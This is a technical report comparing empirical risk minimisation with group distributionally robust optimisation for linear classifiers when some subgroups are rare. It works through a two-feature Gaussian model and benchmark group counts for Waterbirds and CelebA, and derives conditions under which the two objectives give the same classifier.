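# Empirical risk minimisation and group distributionally robust optimisation in linear classifiers with rare subgroups

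## The two training objectives and what a rare subclass is

A linear classifier sorts examples into two classes by adding up weighted measurements and checking the sign of the total. Training chooses the weights using labelled examples. The usual method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all training examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) divides the examples into groups before training, then minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest. When one group is rare, the two methods can produce very different classifiers, though under some conditions they produce the same one.

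### Linear classifiers and their losses

Each example has a vector x of numerical features and a label y, which is +1 or −1. The classifier has a vector w with one weight per feature, and an offset b. Its score for x is w·x + b, the weighted sum of the features plus the offset, and its prediction is sign(w·x + b). The points with a score of zero form the decision boundary, which is a line when there are two features and a flat surface when there are more. Training can only tilt or shift this boundary. From here on, w stands for both the weights and the offset.

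Multiplying the score by the label gives m = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. The error rate is the share of predictions that are wrong, which equals the average 0–1 loss (1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise). People usually want a low error rate, but it is hard to minimise. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that the 0–1 loss is neither convex nor continuous. A small change in w usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, so an optimiser has no slope to follow.

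Practitioners therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth or convex stand-in for the error rate. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), is about 2.13 at m = −2, 0.31 at m = 1 and 0.05 at m = 3. It keeps falling as a correct score grows but never reaches zero. The squared loss, (1 − m)², equals the squared difference between score and label. It is 9, 0 and 4 at the same three points. The prediction at m = 3 is correct, but the squared loss is higher there than at m = 1 because it rises again once the score overshoots the label.

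For any loss, the risk of a classifier is its expected loss on a fresh example from the population, so computing it requires knowing the population. The empirical risk is the average loss over the training examples. ERM minimises the empirical risk, sometimes with a penalty on large weights. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines the generalisation gap as the risk minus the empirical risk, which is how much the training average understates the expected loss.

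### Groups, classes and subclasses

A group is a part of the data on which performance is measured separately, and it may contain both labels. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) groups hospital patients by the combination of medical tests they received, and each group includes patients with different outcomes. A subclass is a group whose members all share one label. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung, where some patients already have a chest drain, the common treatment, and others do not. Both subclasses carry the label "collapsed lung", but a well-known model did substantially worse on the patients without a drain, whom doctors most need to find.

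Class imbalance means that one label is much more common than the other. Subclass imbalance means that the groups within a label differ greatly in size, which can happen even when the labels are balanced. The hypothetical counts below show the combinations, with 1,000 training examples in each case.

| Training set | Label +1, subclass A | Label +1, subclass B | Label −1, subclass C | Label −1, subclass D |
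|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced throughout | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Class imbalance only | 50 | 50 | 450 | 450 |
| Subclass imbalance only | 490 | 10 | 490 | 10 |
| Both | 98 | 2 | 882 | 18 |

The standard remedies for class imbalance do nothing for the third row, since each label already has 500 examples. Per-class scores don't reveal the problem either. *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (Maxson, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a class made up of a large subclass, with 90% of the members, and a small one, with 10%. A classifier recognises 95% of the large subclass and 10% of the small one. Its score for the whole class is 0.865, but weighting the two subclasses equally lowers it to 0.525.

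Rarity is only one reason for poor performance on a subclass. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish it from inherent hardness, their term for the lowest worst-subclass error that any available model can reach. Some subclasses resemble the other class, and changing the training objective does not remove that difficulty. Maxson and colleagues note that some small subclasses are very easy. A small count therefore suggests that a model may perform poorly on a subclass, but does not establish that it does or explain why.

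### The average as a weighted sum

Let p_g be the share of group g in the data and R_g(w) the average loss of classifier w on that group. Adding up the losses group by group and dividing by the total number of examples gives

R(w) = Σ_g p_g R_g(w).

The identity holds both on the training set, where p_g is the group's observed share of the examples, and in the population, where p_g is the probability that a new example belongs to the group. ERM therefore weights each group in proportion to its size.

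In a dataset of 10,000 examples, 100 of which form a rare subclass, a classifier that is wrong on all 100 and right on everything else has an accuracy of 99%. If only two classifiers are available, minimising the error rate can favour the one that fails on the rare subclass. Classifier A is wrong on the whole subclass and on 3% of the remaining examples, which makes 100 + 297 = 397 mistakes. Classifier B is wrong on 5% of every group, which makes 500, so minimising the error rate selects A. Surrogate losses reduce this effect somewhat, because a badly misclassified example can have a loss greater than 1, but each group's average loss is still multiplied by its share of the data, p_g. Even a very high average logistic loss of 5 on the rare subclass would add only 0.05 to the total.

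A and B differ in their worst-group error, the highest share of misclassified examples in any group, which is 100% for A and 5% for B. Many papers report worst-group accuracy instead, which is one minus this error. The worst-group loss is the highest average surrogate loss in any group, and the group with the highest loss can differ from the group with the highest error. Suppose every member of one group has m = 0.1, barely on the right side of the boundary. That group has zero error and a logistic loss of 0.64. In a second group, nine members in ten have m = 5 and the tenth has m = −1. This group has an error of 10% and a loss of 0.14, so it is the worst by error, while the first group is the worst by loss.

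### Group DRO and the worst mixture

Group DRO chooses the classifier that solves

min over w of max over g of R_g(w).

The word "distributionally" in the name comes from another way of stating the problem. Suppose the classifier will meet the same groups after training, but in unknown proportions λ_1, λ_2 and so on, which are non-negative and sum to one. Its expected loss will be Σ_g λ_g R_g(w), and the objective is to choose w to minimise this loss under the worst possible proportions.

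The worst proportions always put everything on one group. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers it averages, so no mixture has a higher loss than max_g R_g(w), and the mixture consisting only of the worst group attains that value. With group losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, equal proportions give 0.47. Each bit of weight moved from the first two groups to the third raises the total, until the third has all of it and the total is 0.9. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, state the same fact in the language of linear programming: a linear function over the set of all mixtures reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corners are the single groups. (If two groups tie for the worst, mixtures of those two do equally badly, but no worse.)

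Which group has the highest loss depends on w, so group DRO is not the same as training on the worst group alone. Moving the boundary to lower one group's loss may raise another's until it becomes the maximum, and the solution often lies where two or more groups tie for the highest loss. The worst group need not be the smallest.

In return, the designer gets a bound on the expected loss under any future mixture of the groups. If the worst-group risk in the population is 0.4, the expected loss is at most 0.4 whatever the groups' proportions. The bound holds only if the distribution of examples within each group stays the same. It also applies to the population, whereas in practice group DRO minimises the largest average training loss among the groups. The generalisation gap differs between groups and can be large in a group with a few dozen training examples.

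The method requires the group label of every training example, but the classifier has no access to group labels at prediction time.

In this report, "the gap" means the worst-group loss of the ERM classifier minus that of the group DRO classifier, or the same difference in worst-group error where the text says so. When both methods are fitted over the same set of classifiers with no added penalty, the gap in training loss cannot be negative, because group DRO minimises the worst-group training loss. The gap can be negative when it is measured in error or on new data.

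### Groups versus a ball of distributions

Group DRO is a special case of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution in a specified set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. A more recent version uses the set of all distributions within a chosen distance, or radius, of a reference distribution, typically the training data. When the radius is zero, the set contains only the training data, and DRO is the same as minimising the average training loss.

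Within a ball defined by an f-divergence, a family of distance measures built on ratios of probabilities, the adversary can change the weight of each example separately. In classification, this freedom stops the objective from protecting rare subclasses. Hu and colleagues proved that under the 0–1 loss, the worst-case error over such a ball ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate, as long as the worst-case error stays below 100%. Every mistake has the same loss, so the adversary shifts weight from correct examples to incorrect ones, and the worst-case error depends only on the total share of mistakes, not on where they fall. Suppose two classifiers each have an error rate of 1%, but one gets an entire 1% subclass wrong while the other's mistakes are spread evenly over all groups. They have the same worst-case error over the ball, although their worst-group errors are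 100% and 1%.

A second objection concerns which examples receive the extra weight. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) observed that making a model robust to arbitrary subsets of a text corpus means making it robust to the hardest and oddest sentences. In their toy corpus of six sentences, one of them ungrammatical, the resulting model assigns the ungrammatical sentence as much probability as the valid ones. Using groups avoids both problems because the adversary can raise the weight of a whole group but not of individual examples within it. However, somebody has to choose the groups, and the protection covers only the groups they choose.

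### Origins

Hu and colleagues proposed the group version to address the ball's failure, and tested it with linear models. The user sorts the training data into categories, such as labels or subclasses, and the adversary may change only the categories' proportions, within a limited distance of the training proportions. Oren and colleagues developed a similar design for language modelling. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. A model trained only on restaurant and business reviews had a perplexity of 32 on reviews, while one trained on 10% reviews and 90% news had a perplexity of 43. They made the model robust to shifts among topics, with a cap on how far any topic's share could grow.

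Sagawa and colleagues credit both papers with the group DRO setting, but their own formulation, which is the one defined above, allows any mixture of the groups. If each group were capped at five times its training share, a 1% group could make up at most 5% of the objective, whereas without a cap it could make up all of it. Sohoni and colleagues then addressed unlabelled subclasses, which they estimated by clustering before applying group DRO.

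### Waterbirds and CelebA

Waterbirds is one of two image datasets that recur in this literature. Sagawa and colleagues built it by cutting birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds. In the training set, they placed 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The bird is called a core feature because it is tied to the label in every group, while the background is a spurious feature, tied to the label only in the majority groups.

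CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. Here the label is whether the person's hair is blond, and the spurious feature is the person's recorded sex. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) lists the group sizes used to calculate the shares below.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
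| | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| | Total | 4,795 | | 5,794 |
| CelebA | Not blond, female | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| | Not blond, male | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| | Blond, female | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| | Blond, male | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |
| | Total | 162,770 | | 19,962 |

Waterbirds and CelebA are often used together, but they differ in which labels have a rare subclass and in how well the spurious feature alone predicts the label. In Waterbirds, both labels have a rare subclass. A classifier that used only the background would misclassify all 240 training images in the two rare groups and no others, for an accuracy of 95% on the 4,795 images. In CelebA, only the blond label has a rare subclass. Predicting "blond" for every woman and "not blond" for every man would be wrong on 45%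 of the training images, compared with 15% for always predicting "not blond". Sex is useful there only in combination with visible features of the hair. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) reports that the worst-group accuracies of different methods on the two datasets are only mildly correlated.

Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between backgrounds in the Waterbirds test set, so that the rare groups would have enough images to measure. They compute average accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. The CelebA test set keeps its natural proportions and has only 180 images of blond men. At a true accuracy of 80%, an estimate from 180 images has a standard error of about three percentage points, so small differences between methods in CelebA's worst group are weak evidence that one method is better.

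## A worked example with one reliable and one misleading feature

In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label, and the background matches the label in 95% of the training images. The model in this section has the same structure but only two numerical features per example, so both classifiers can be written down exactly. The calculations use the population distribution, so none of the errors come from having too few training examples.

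### The data and the error formulas

The label y and an attribute a each equal +1 or −1 with probability 1/2, and a = y with probability p, where p is at least 1/2. The two features are

x_c = y·m_c + noise
x_s = a·m_s + noise

with independent noise terms from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The core feature x_c depends on the label in the same way in every group. The spurious feature x_s depends on the attribute, so it indicates the correct label only when a = y. The positive constants m_c and m_s give the strength of each feature in standard deviations of the noise. At m_s = 2, guessing the attribute from the sign of x_s is wrong 2.3% of the time. At m_s = 0.2, it is wrong 42% of the time.

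The groups are the four combinations of y and a. Reversing every sign turns the group (+1, +1) into (−1, −1) and the group (+1, −1) into (−1, +1), so the best offset b is zero and the two groups in each pair have equal errors. The four groups therefore reduce to two, a majority with a = y, which makes up a share p of the data, and a minority with a = −y, which makes up the rest.

For a majority example with y = +1, the score w_c x_c + w_s x_s follows a normal distribution with mean w_c m_c + w_s m_s and standard deviation |w| = √(w_c² + w_s²). The prediction is wrong when the score falls below zero. Writing Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, the errors are

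majority error = Φ(−(w_c m_c + w_s m_s) / |w|)
minority error = Φ(−(w_c m_c − w_s m_s) / |w|)

The minority and majority errors depend only on the ratio w_s/w_c, provided w_c is positive. Raising the ratio from zero always increases the minority error. It reduces the majority error until the ratio reaches m_s/m_c, where the majority error is lowest.

### The ERM classifier under squared loss

With squared loss, ERM is ordinary least-squares regression of the label on the two features. Let r = 2p − 1, the correlation between the attribute and the label. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero for each weight gives

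(1 + m_c²) w_c + r m_c m_s w_s = m_c
r m_c m_s w_c + (1 + m_s²) w_s = r m_s

The coefficients on the left are the averages of x_c², x_c x_s and x_s². The right-hand sides are the averages of y x_c and y x_s. Solving the pair gives w_c = m_c(1 + m_s²(1 − r²))/D and w_s = r m_s/D with the same positive denominator D, so

w_s / w_c = r m_s / (m_c (1 + m_s²(1 − r²))).

In the formula, least squares weights each feature in proportion to its mean divided by its variance among examples with label +1. Among them, the core feature has mean m_c and variance 1, while the spurious feature has mean r m_s and variance 1 + m_s²(1 − r²). The spurious feature has extra variance because a is +1 in some of these examples and −1 in others. If the attribute is unrelated to the label (r = 0), the spurious feature gets no weight. If the attribute and label always agree (r = 1), the ratio of the spurious weight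 to the core weight is m_s/m_c, and the classifier is the best one for the majority.

In *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*, Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024) derived the least-squares solution for four Gaussian groups with any common covariance matrix. Their solution reduces to the ratio above when the noise is independent with unit variance.

### The group DRO classifier

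The minority's loss at weights (w_c, w_s) equals the majority's loss at (w_c, −w_s), because changing the sign of w_s has the same effect as changing the sign of the attribute. Let F(w_c, w_s) be the larger of the two losses. Changing the sign of w_s swaps the losses and leaves F unchanged.

F is also convex for any convex surrogate loss, since each group's loss is an average of convex functions and the maximum of convex functions is convex. The point (w_c, 0) lies halfway between (w_c, w_s) and (w_c, −w_s), so convexity gives

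F(w_c, 0) ≤ ½F(w_c, w_s) + ½F(w_c, −w_s) = F(w_c, w_s).

Removing the spurious feature therefore never raises the worst-group loss. Under the squared and logistic losses, removing it lowers that loss whenever w_s is not zero, so group DRO sets w_s = 0. Both errors are then Φ(−m_c), regardless of p and m_s.

This argument does not cover the error rate, because the error rate is not convex and a symmetric non-convex function can have its lowest points away from the axis of symmetry. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) make this point about the same two-feature model in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* and give a direct proof. The worse of the two errors is Φ(−(w_c m_c − |w_s| m_s)/|w|). The fraction is at most w_c m_c/|w|, which is at most m_c, and it equals m_c only when w_s = 0 and w_c is positive. In this model, the classifier with the lowest worst-group loss therefore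 also has the lowest worst-group error, but this does not hold for data in general.

Garg and colleagues also compare this single classifier with two specialists, one fitted to the majority and one to the minority. For m_c = 1 and m_s = 2, each specialist has an error of 1.3% on its own group, against 15.9% for the single classifier. They present this difference of 14.6 percentage points as removable by using separate classifiers. However, choosing the right specialist requires knowing whether the attribute agrees with the label, and knowing that along with x_s is nearly enough to determine the label.

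No classifier that receives only the two features, linear or nonlinear, can reach 1.3% error in every group. The groups (+1, −1) and (−1, −1) have the same distribution of x_s and differ only in the core feature, whose means are 2m_c apart, so any rule misclassifies at least a fraction Φ(−m_c) = 15.9% of one of them. Group DRO attains this limit, so 15.9% is the lowest worst-group error possible on this data without group information at prediction time.

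### The errors side by side

The table uses m_c = 1 throughout, so the group DRO classifier has an error of 15.9% in every group and on average. The ERM classifier minimises squared loss, and its worst group is always the minority.

| m_s | p | w_s/w_c under ERM | ERM, majority error | ERM, minority error | ERM, average error | Group DRO, every group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.69 | 1.3% | 88.7% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
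| 2 | 0.95 | 1.02 | 1.7% | 76.8% | 5.4% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.34 | 5.6% | 37.9% | 12.1% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 12.3% | 20.3% | 15.5% | 15.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 15.4% | 17.1% | 15.5% | 15.9% |

The second row has the same 95% agreement as Waterbirds. With r = 0.9, the ratio is 1.8/1.76 = 1.023 and |w| is 1.430 when w_c = 1. The minority error is Φ((2.045 − 1)/1.430) = Φ(0.731) = 76.8%, and the majority error is Φ(−3.045/1.430) = Φ(−2.129) = 1.7%. The gap in worst-group error is 60.9 percentage points.

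Group DRO closes this gap but makes many more mistakes overall. Among 10,000 examples with the training proportions, ERM makes about 540 mistakes, 384 of them on the 500 minority examples. Group DRO makes about 1,590, with roughly 300 fewer on the minority and roughly 1,350 more on the majority. If the minority becomes more common after training, group DRO has the lower average error once the minority makes up more than 19% of the data.

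The choice of objective matters much less in the last two rows. At p = 0.6 the spurious feature is stronger than the core feature, but its correlation with the label is so weak that least squares gives it only a twelfth of the core feature's weight. At m_s = 0.2 the correlation is as high as in the Waterbirds-like row, but the feature carries little information about the attribute. Its weight is moderate, but its contribution to the mean score, w_s m_s, is under 4% of the core feature's. A 5% minority can have an error of 76.8% or 17.1% depending on the strength of the spurious feature, so rarity alone does not determine the gap. In this model the gap vanishes only when r or m_s is zero. The next section covers the general conditions for a zero gap.

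A stronger core feature reduces the worst-group error of both ERM and group DRO, but it does not reduce the ratio between them. With m_c = 2, m_s = 2 and p = 0.95, the worst-group error is 19.2% for ERM and 2.3% for group DRO.

### When ERM does worse than chance on the minority

A minority error above 50% means that guessing at random would do better. It occurs when the spurious feature's contribution to the mean score exceeds the core feature's, so that w_s m_s > w_c m_c. Substituting the least-squares ratio and rearranging gives

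m_c² (1 + m_s²(1 − r²)) < r m_s².

The left side is at least m_c², and r is at most 1, so the condition requires m_s > m_c. If the spurious feature is no stronger than the core feature, the minority error stays at or below 50%, however rare the minority is.

With m_c = 1 and m_s = 2, the condition becomes 4r² + 4r > 5, which holds when r is above 0.725, or p above 0.862. The classifier therefore does worse than chance on the minority when the minority is less than about 14% of the data. As m_s grows without limit, the critical value of p falls towards 0.809. So when m_c = 1, the classifier's error on a minority of more than 19.1% never exceeds 50%, however strong the spurious feature is.

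As p approaches 1, the ratio approaches m_s/m_c and the minority error in the example approaches 91.0%. The logistic loss has the same limit. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) derives the direction of w under that loss when the minority groups are almost absent, and in the two-feature model this direction has the ratio m_s/m_c. The least-squares formula also describes how the error changes at less extreme values of p, which the paper's result does not cover.

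### Minimising the average error itself

Squared loss penalises a correct score for being too large, which might seem to explain the poor minority error. The Gaussian model allows a direct check, because the classifier with the lowest average error has a nearly explicit form. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, restate it from earlier work by two of them. Write the ratio as w_s/w_c = τ m_s/m_c. Then τ satisfies

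τ = tanh( ½ log(p/(1 − p)) − τ m_c² m_s² / (m_c² + τ² m_s²) ).

For m_c = 1, m_s = 2 and p = 0.95, the solution is τ = 0.445, so w_s/w_c is 0.89, compared with 1.02 under squared loss. The minority error falls from 76.8% to 72.0%, and the average error from 5.42% to 5.40%. Most of the minority is still misclassified when the average error is minimised exactly, so the high minority error is not an artefact of the surrogate.

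The surrogate loss can still increase the minority error. Suppose m_s grows without limit while m_c stays at 1 and p at 0.95, so that the classifier effectively observes the attribute without noise. The minority error then approaches 68% for the exact minimiser and 100% for least squares. Least squares does worse because squared loss is lowest when scores are close to +1 or −1, and a noise-free attribute gives such scores for 95% of the examples.

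Wang and colleagues use the formula to study training data altered by adversarial perturbations, which are small changes chosen to increase a classifier's loss. They find that shifting every feature by the same small amount can reduce reliance on the spurious feature when the core feature is stronger, but increases it when the spurious feature is stronger and the correlation is severe. A possible explanation from the two-feature model is that, near p = 1, a shift of size ε changes the ratio from m_s/m_c to (m_s − ε)/(m_c − ε), which is lower if m_s < m_c and higher if m_s > m_c.

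### Unequal proportions and several attributes

In the example, both labels have a rare subclass of the same size, unlike in CelebA. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the Gaussian model to arbitrary group proportions, which requires an offset b as well as the weights.

Consider a least-squares example with m_c = 1 and m_s = 2 in which the two labels are equally common. The attribute agrees with the label for 95% of the examples labelled +1 but only half of those labelled −1. The rare subclass is then 2.5% of the data, the same size as each rare subclass in the Waterbirds-like case, but ERM's error on it is 41.3% instead of 76.8% because the attribute is less useful for predicting the label overall. ERM also has an error of 24.7% on the group with label −1 and attribute +1, which is a quarter of the data. The group DRO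 classifier is unchanged because its objective does not depend on the group proportions.

Pan and colleagues also consider several attributes and show that the classifier with the lowest average error needs only one coefficient per attribute, plus the offset, even if many measurements depend on each attribute. The symmetry argument for group DRO also extends to several attributes if every combination of attribute values is a group and the noise is independent across attributes. Reversing the sign of any spurious weight then only rearranges the groups' losses, so group DRO sets all the spurious weights to zero.

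The main question is whether training data must be balanced for a classifier to do well on all groups. With both features at a strength of √2, the mean of the four group accuracies is 92.1% for balanced data. Of the 49³ sets of training proportions tested, a tenth give a mean of at least 91.8%, so many unbalanced datasets come close.

However, the mean over groups can stay almost the same while worst-group accuracy falls. At p = 0.6, the same formulas give a mean of 92.0%, only about 0.1 points below its value at balance, while worst-group accuracy falls by 1.5 points to 90.6%. Near balance, a small spurious weight raises accuracy in half of the groups about as much as it lowers accuracy in the other half, so the mean barely changes, but worst-group accuracy falls in proportion to the weight. Pan and colleagues report worst-group accuracy in their experiments, but their global analysis concerns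 the mean, and they leave open the question of a general theoretical link between the two measures.

### Correlated noise

The group DRO solution depends most on the assumption that the noise in the two features is independent. Welfert and colleagues and Park and colleagues allow any covariance matrix Σ that is the same in every group. The error formulas then keep the same form, except that √(wᵀΣw) replaces |w|.

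Let the two noise terms have variance 1 and correlation ρ. The group DRO solution is still w_s = 0 when |ρ| m_c ≤ m_s. When |ρ| m_c > m_s, group DRO gives the spurious feature nonzero weight, despite its unreliable relation to the label, because it helps measure the noise in the core feature. With m_c = 1, m_s = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the best choice is w_s = −w_c/3. Subtracting a third of x_s removes some of the shared noise and reduces the worst-group error from 15.9% with w_s = 0 to 14.5%. The majority is now the worst group, because the negative weight lowers its mean margin.

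Welfert and colleagues prove that least squares has a strictly higher worst-group error on the original data than with equal weight on all four groups, as long as the minority groups are under-represented. The proof assumes that the core and spurious directions are orthogonal once Σ is taken into account, which in the two-feature model means ρ = 0. The same example shows that the result can fail without this assumption. With ρ = 0.5, m_s = 0.2 and p = 0.95, the worst-group error is 14.5% on the original data and 14.8% with equal weights.

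### Errors in the group labels

Group DRO also depends on correct group labels. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024) gives a population analysis of groups whose attribute labels contain random errors. It assumes that each group has a symmetric distribution with its own mean and a shared covariance. Balancing the groups by giving more weight to small ones or by discarding examples from large ones gives the same worst-group accuracy, which falls as the labels become noisier. ERM is unaffected because it does not use the attribute.

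The two-feature model shows roughly how much errors in the recorded attribute affect group DRO. Suppose that m_c = 1, m_s = 2 and p = 0.95, and that the recorded attribute is wrong for a random 10% of examples. True minority examples in the recorded minority then make up 4.5% of all the data, and majority examples wrongly recorded there make up 9.5%, so only 32% of the recorded minority is genuine. No mixture of the recorded groups has a larger share of true minority examples or a higher minimum squared loss, so group DRO produces the ERM classifier for p = 0.68. The error on the true minority rises from 15.9% to 25.0%, still far below the 76.8% of ordinary ERM.

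### Rescaled features

Multiplying the spurious feature and its noise by a constant does not change any of these results, because least squares divides that feature's weight by the same constant and every prediction stays the same. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) simulate data of this kind with the spurious feature scaled up by a factor of five. Both features have a strength of 10 and p is 0.9. Once the scaling is undone, the population formula gives w_s/w_c = 0.02 and a minority error of practically zero.

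In their experiments, ERM nevertheless performed badly on the minority when they added many pure noise features. This effect arises from finite training sets and belongs with the discussion of separable data. Their remedy is whitening, which rescales and recombines the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They prove that when noise features outnumber examples, the core and spurious weights of the max-margin classifier on whitened data approach fixed limits as the dataset grows. The ratio of these limits is the population least-squares ratio derived above, which gives the core feature almost all the weight in their simulation.

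## When one linear classifier can serve every group

In the two-feature model, the gap is zero only when the attribute is unrelated to the label or the spurious feature carries no information. These are instances of two more general conditions, that the groups have equal losses under the ERM classifier or that one classifier is the best available for every group. The proofs use only the identity R(w) = Σ_g p_g R_g(w) with every share p_g positive, so they hold for both training averages and population risks.

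### Equal losses or a shared optimum

Let ŵ be the ERM classifier, and suppose it has the same loss c in every group. Any other classifier w has an average loss of at least c, and its largest group loss is at least its average, so

max_g R_g(w) ≥ Σ_g p_g R_g(w) ≥ c = max_g R_g(ŵ).

No classifier has a lower worst-group loss than ŵ, so ŵ also solves group DRO. The argument works for any loss and any set of classifiers. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that any classifier whose group losses differ from ERM's has a higher loss than ERM in at least one group. When ERM's group losses are all equal, that increase raises the worst-group loss.

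If the groups' losses at ŵ differ, whether ŵ can serve every group depends on the gradients of those losses. Suppose two groups, A and B, have smooth convex losses, and B has the higher loss at ŵ. A zero gradient means that no small change in the weights lowers the loss to first order, and for a convex loss it means that the loss is at its minimum.

- If B's gradient at ŵ is not zero, a small enough step against it lowers B's loss while A's stays below B's. The worst-group loss falls, so the gap is positive.
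- If B's gradient at ŵ is zero, ŵ minimises B's loss. Every classifier has a worst-group loss at least as high as its loss on B, so none improves on ŵ and the gap is zero.

With two groups, the gap is therefore zero exactly when the two losses are equal at the ERM solution ŵ or the worse group's gradient is zero there. In the second case, the other group's gradient must also be zero, because p_A ∇R_A + p_B ∇R_B = 0 at ŵ, so ŵ is the best classifier for both groups.

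The two-feature model has an example of each. When the attribute is unrelated to the label (r = 0), the majority and minority have equal losses under ERM, even though each group would do better with its own classifier that used the spurious feature. When m_s = 0, the spurious feature is pure noise and the two groups have the same best classifier.

### A limit on the gap

When neither condition holds, the size of the worst group limits how much ERM can lose. Let g be ERM's worst group and w* the group DRO classifier. If losses are never negative, then

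p_g R_g(ŵ) ≤ R(ŵ) ≤ R(w*) ≤ max_h R_h(w*).

Suppose g is the group with the highest loss under ERM, and p_g is its share of the data. Its loss multiplied by p_g is at most ERM's average loss, since the average also includes the other groups' losses. ERM's average loss is at most that of group DRO, because ERM minimises the average, and group DRO's average loss is at most its worst-group loss. Dividing by p_g then bounds ERM's worst-group loss by 1/p_g times that of group DRO. If some classifier has zero loss in every group, ERM's worst-group loss is therefore also zero, however rare the group.

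In the example with m_c = 1, m_s = 2 and p = 0.95, the minority is 5% of the data, so the limit on the ratio is 20. The classifier with the lowest average error has a minority error of 72.0%, against 15.9% for group DRO, a ratio of 4.5. The ratio can reach the limit in other cases, such as the earlier pair of classifiers. Both have an average error of 1%, so ERM may select the one with a worst-group error of 100% instead of the one with 1%.

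The bound applies to the loss that training minimises, so it does not limit the ratio of errors when that loss is a surrogate. In the two-feature model with m_c = 2, m_s = 10 and p = 0.95, least squares has a minority error of 59.6% and group DRO has 2.3%, a ratio of 26, which is above the limit of 20. Their squared losses on the minority are 1.16 and 0.20, a ratio of 5.8, which is within the limit.

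### Groups that differ only in their inputs

The groups share an optimal linear classifier if two conditions hold. The first is covariate shift, where the groups differ in how often each input x occurs but the probability of each label given x is the same in every group. The second is that the linear class contains the rule relating x to the label. For the logistic loss, this means that some w gives the correct log-odds of the label at every x.

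That w then has the lowest expected loss at each x separately. Tian (2024) proves this in *Lecture 3* by showing that the extra loss of any other parameter at x is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative. Averaging over any group's inputs preserves the inequality, so the same w minimises the loss of every group, and therefore both the average and the maximum.

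For example, let the log-odds of a positive label equal x. Group A's inputs are −4 and 4, equally often, and group B's are −1 and 1. The classifier with weight w = 1 and bias b = 0 misclassifies 1.8% of A and 26.9% of B, whose inputs lie closer to the boundary. Both ERM and group DRO yield this classifier, even if B is only 0.1% of the population. The groups have very different losses, but no linear classifier has a lower loss on B.

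Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, treat the general case as a game in which a learner chooses the model and an adversary reweights the inputs. The adversary may, for example, assign one weight to each of several disjoint groups, such as age ranges. They prove that if one model is best under every reweighting available to the adversary, so is the model fitted without reweighting. For groups, this is because if some classifier attains the minimum loss in every group, any classifier that misses the minimum in one group has a higher average loss, so it cannot be the ERM solution.

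By the theorem, if ERM and the robust method have different worst-case losses, no single model is best under every reweighting. If the losses are equal, such a model may or may not exist. In the two-feature model at r = 0, for example, the losses are equal although the groups have different optima. Wen and colleagues consider such coincidences contrived and found none in their experiments, but a designer can easily create one by balancing the groups.

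Minimising the average logistic loss is the same as maximising the likelihood of the labels, and statisticians had already studied how reweighting affects maximum likelihood. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, considered data whose inputs are distributed differently from those in the population of interest. Equal weights are optimal as the sample grows if the model is correct. If it is incorrect, the optimal weight as the sample grows is the density of the input in the population divided by its density in the data, while for moderate samples the best weights lie between these and equal weights.

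*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) adds a finite-sample guarantee that, for a large set of problems with a correctly specified model, no method improves on the worst-case error of unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. Under these conditions the classifier also learns the minority's rule from the majority's examples, but it learns slowly if the majority's inputs barely vary in a direction that matters for the minority.

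### When the linear class does not contain the rule

Even when all groups share a labelling rule, one linear classifier may not serve them all if no linear classifier can express that rule. Suppose the label is positive when x is above 1 or below −1, and negative otherwise. Group A's inputs are uniform on [0, 3] and group B's on [−3, 0]. With x as the only feature, a linear classifier has only one threshold. If A is more than half of the data, minimising the error rate puts the threshold at 1 and predicts positive above it, which is always right on A but wrong on two thirds of B. The lowest possible worst-group error is one third, which group DRO attains by predicting positive for every input.

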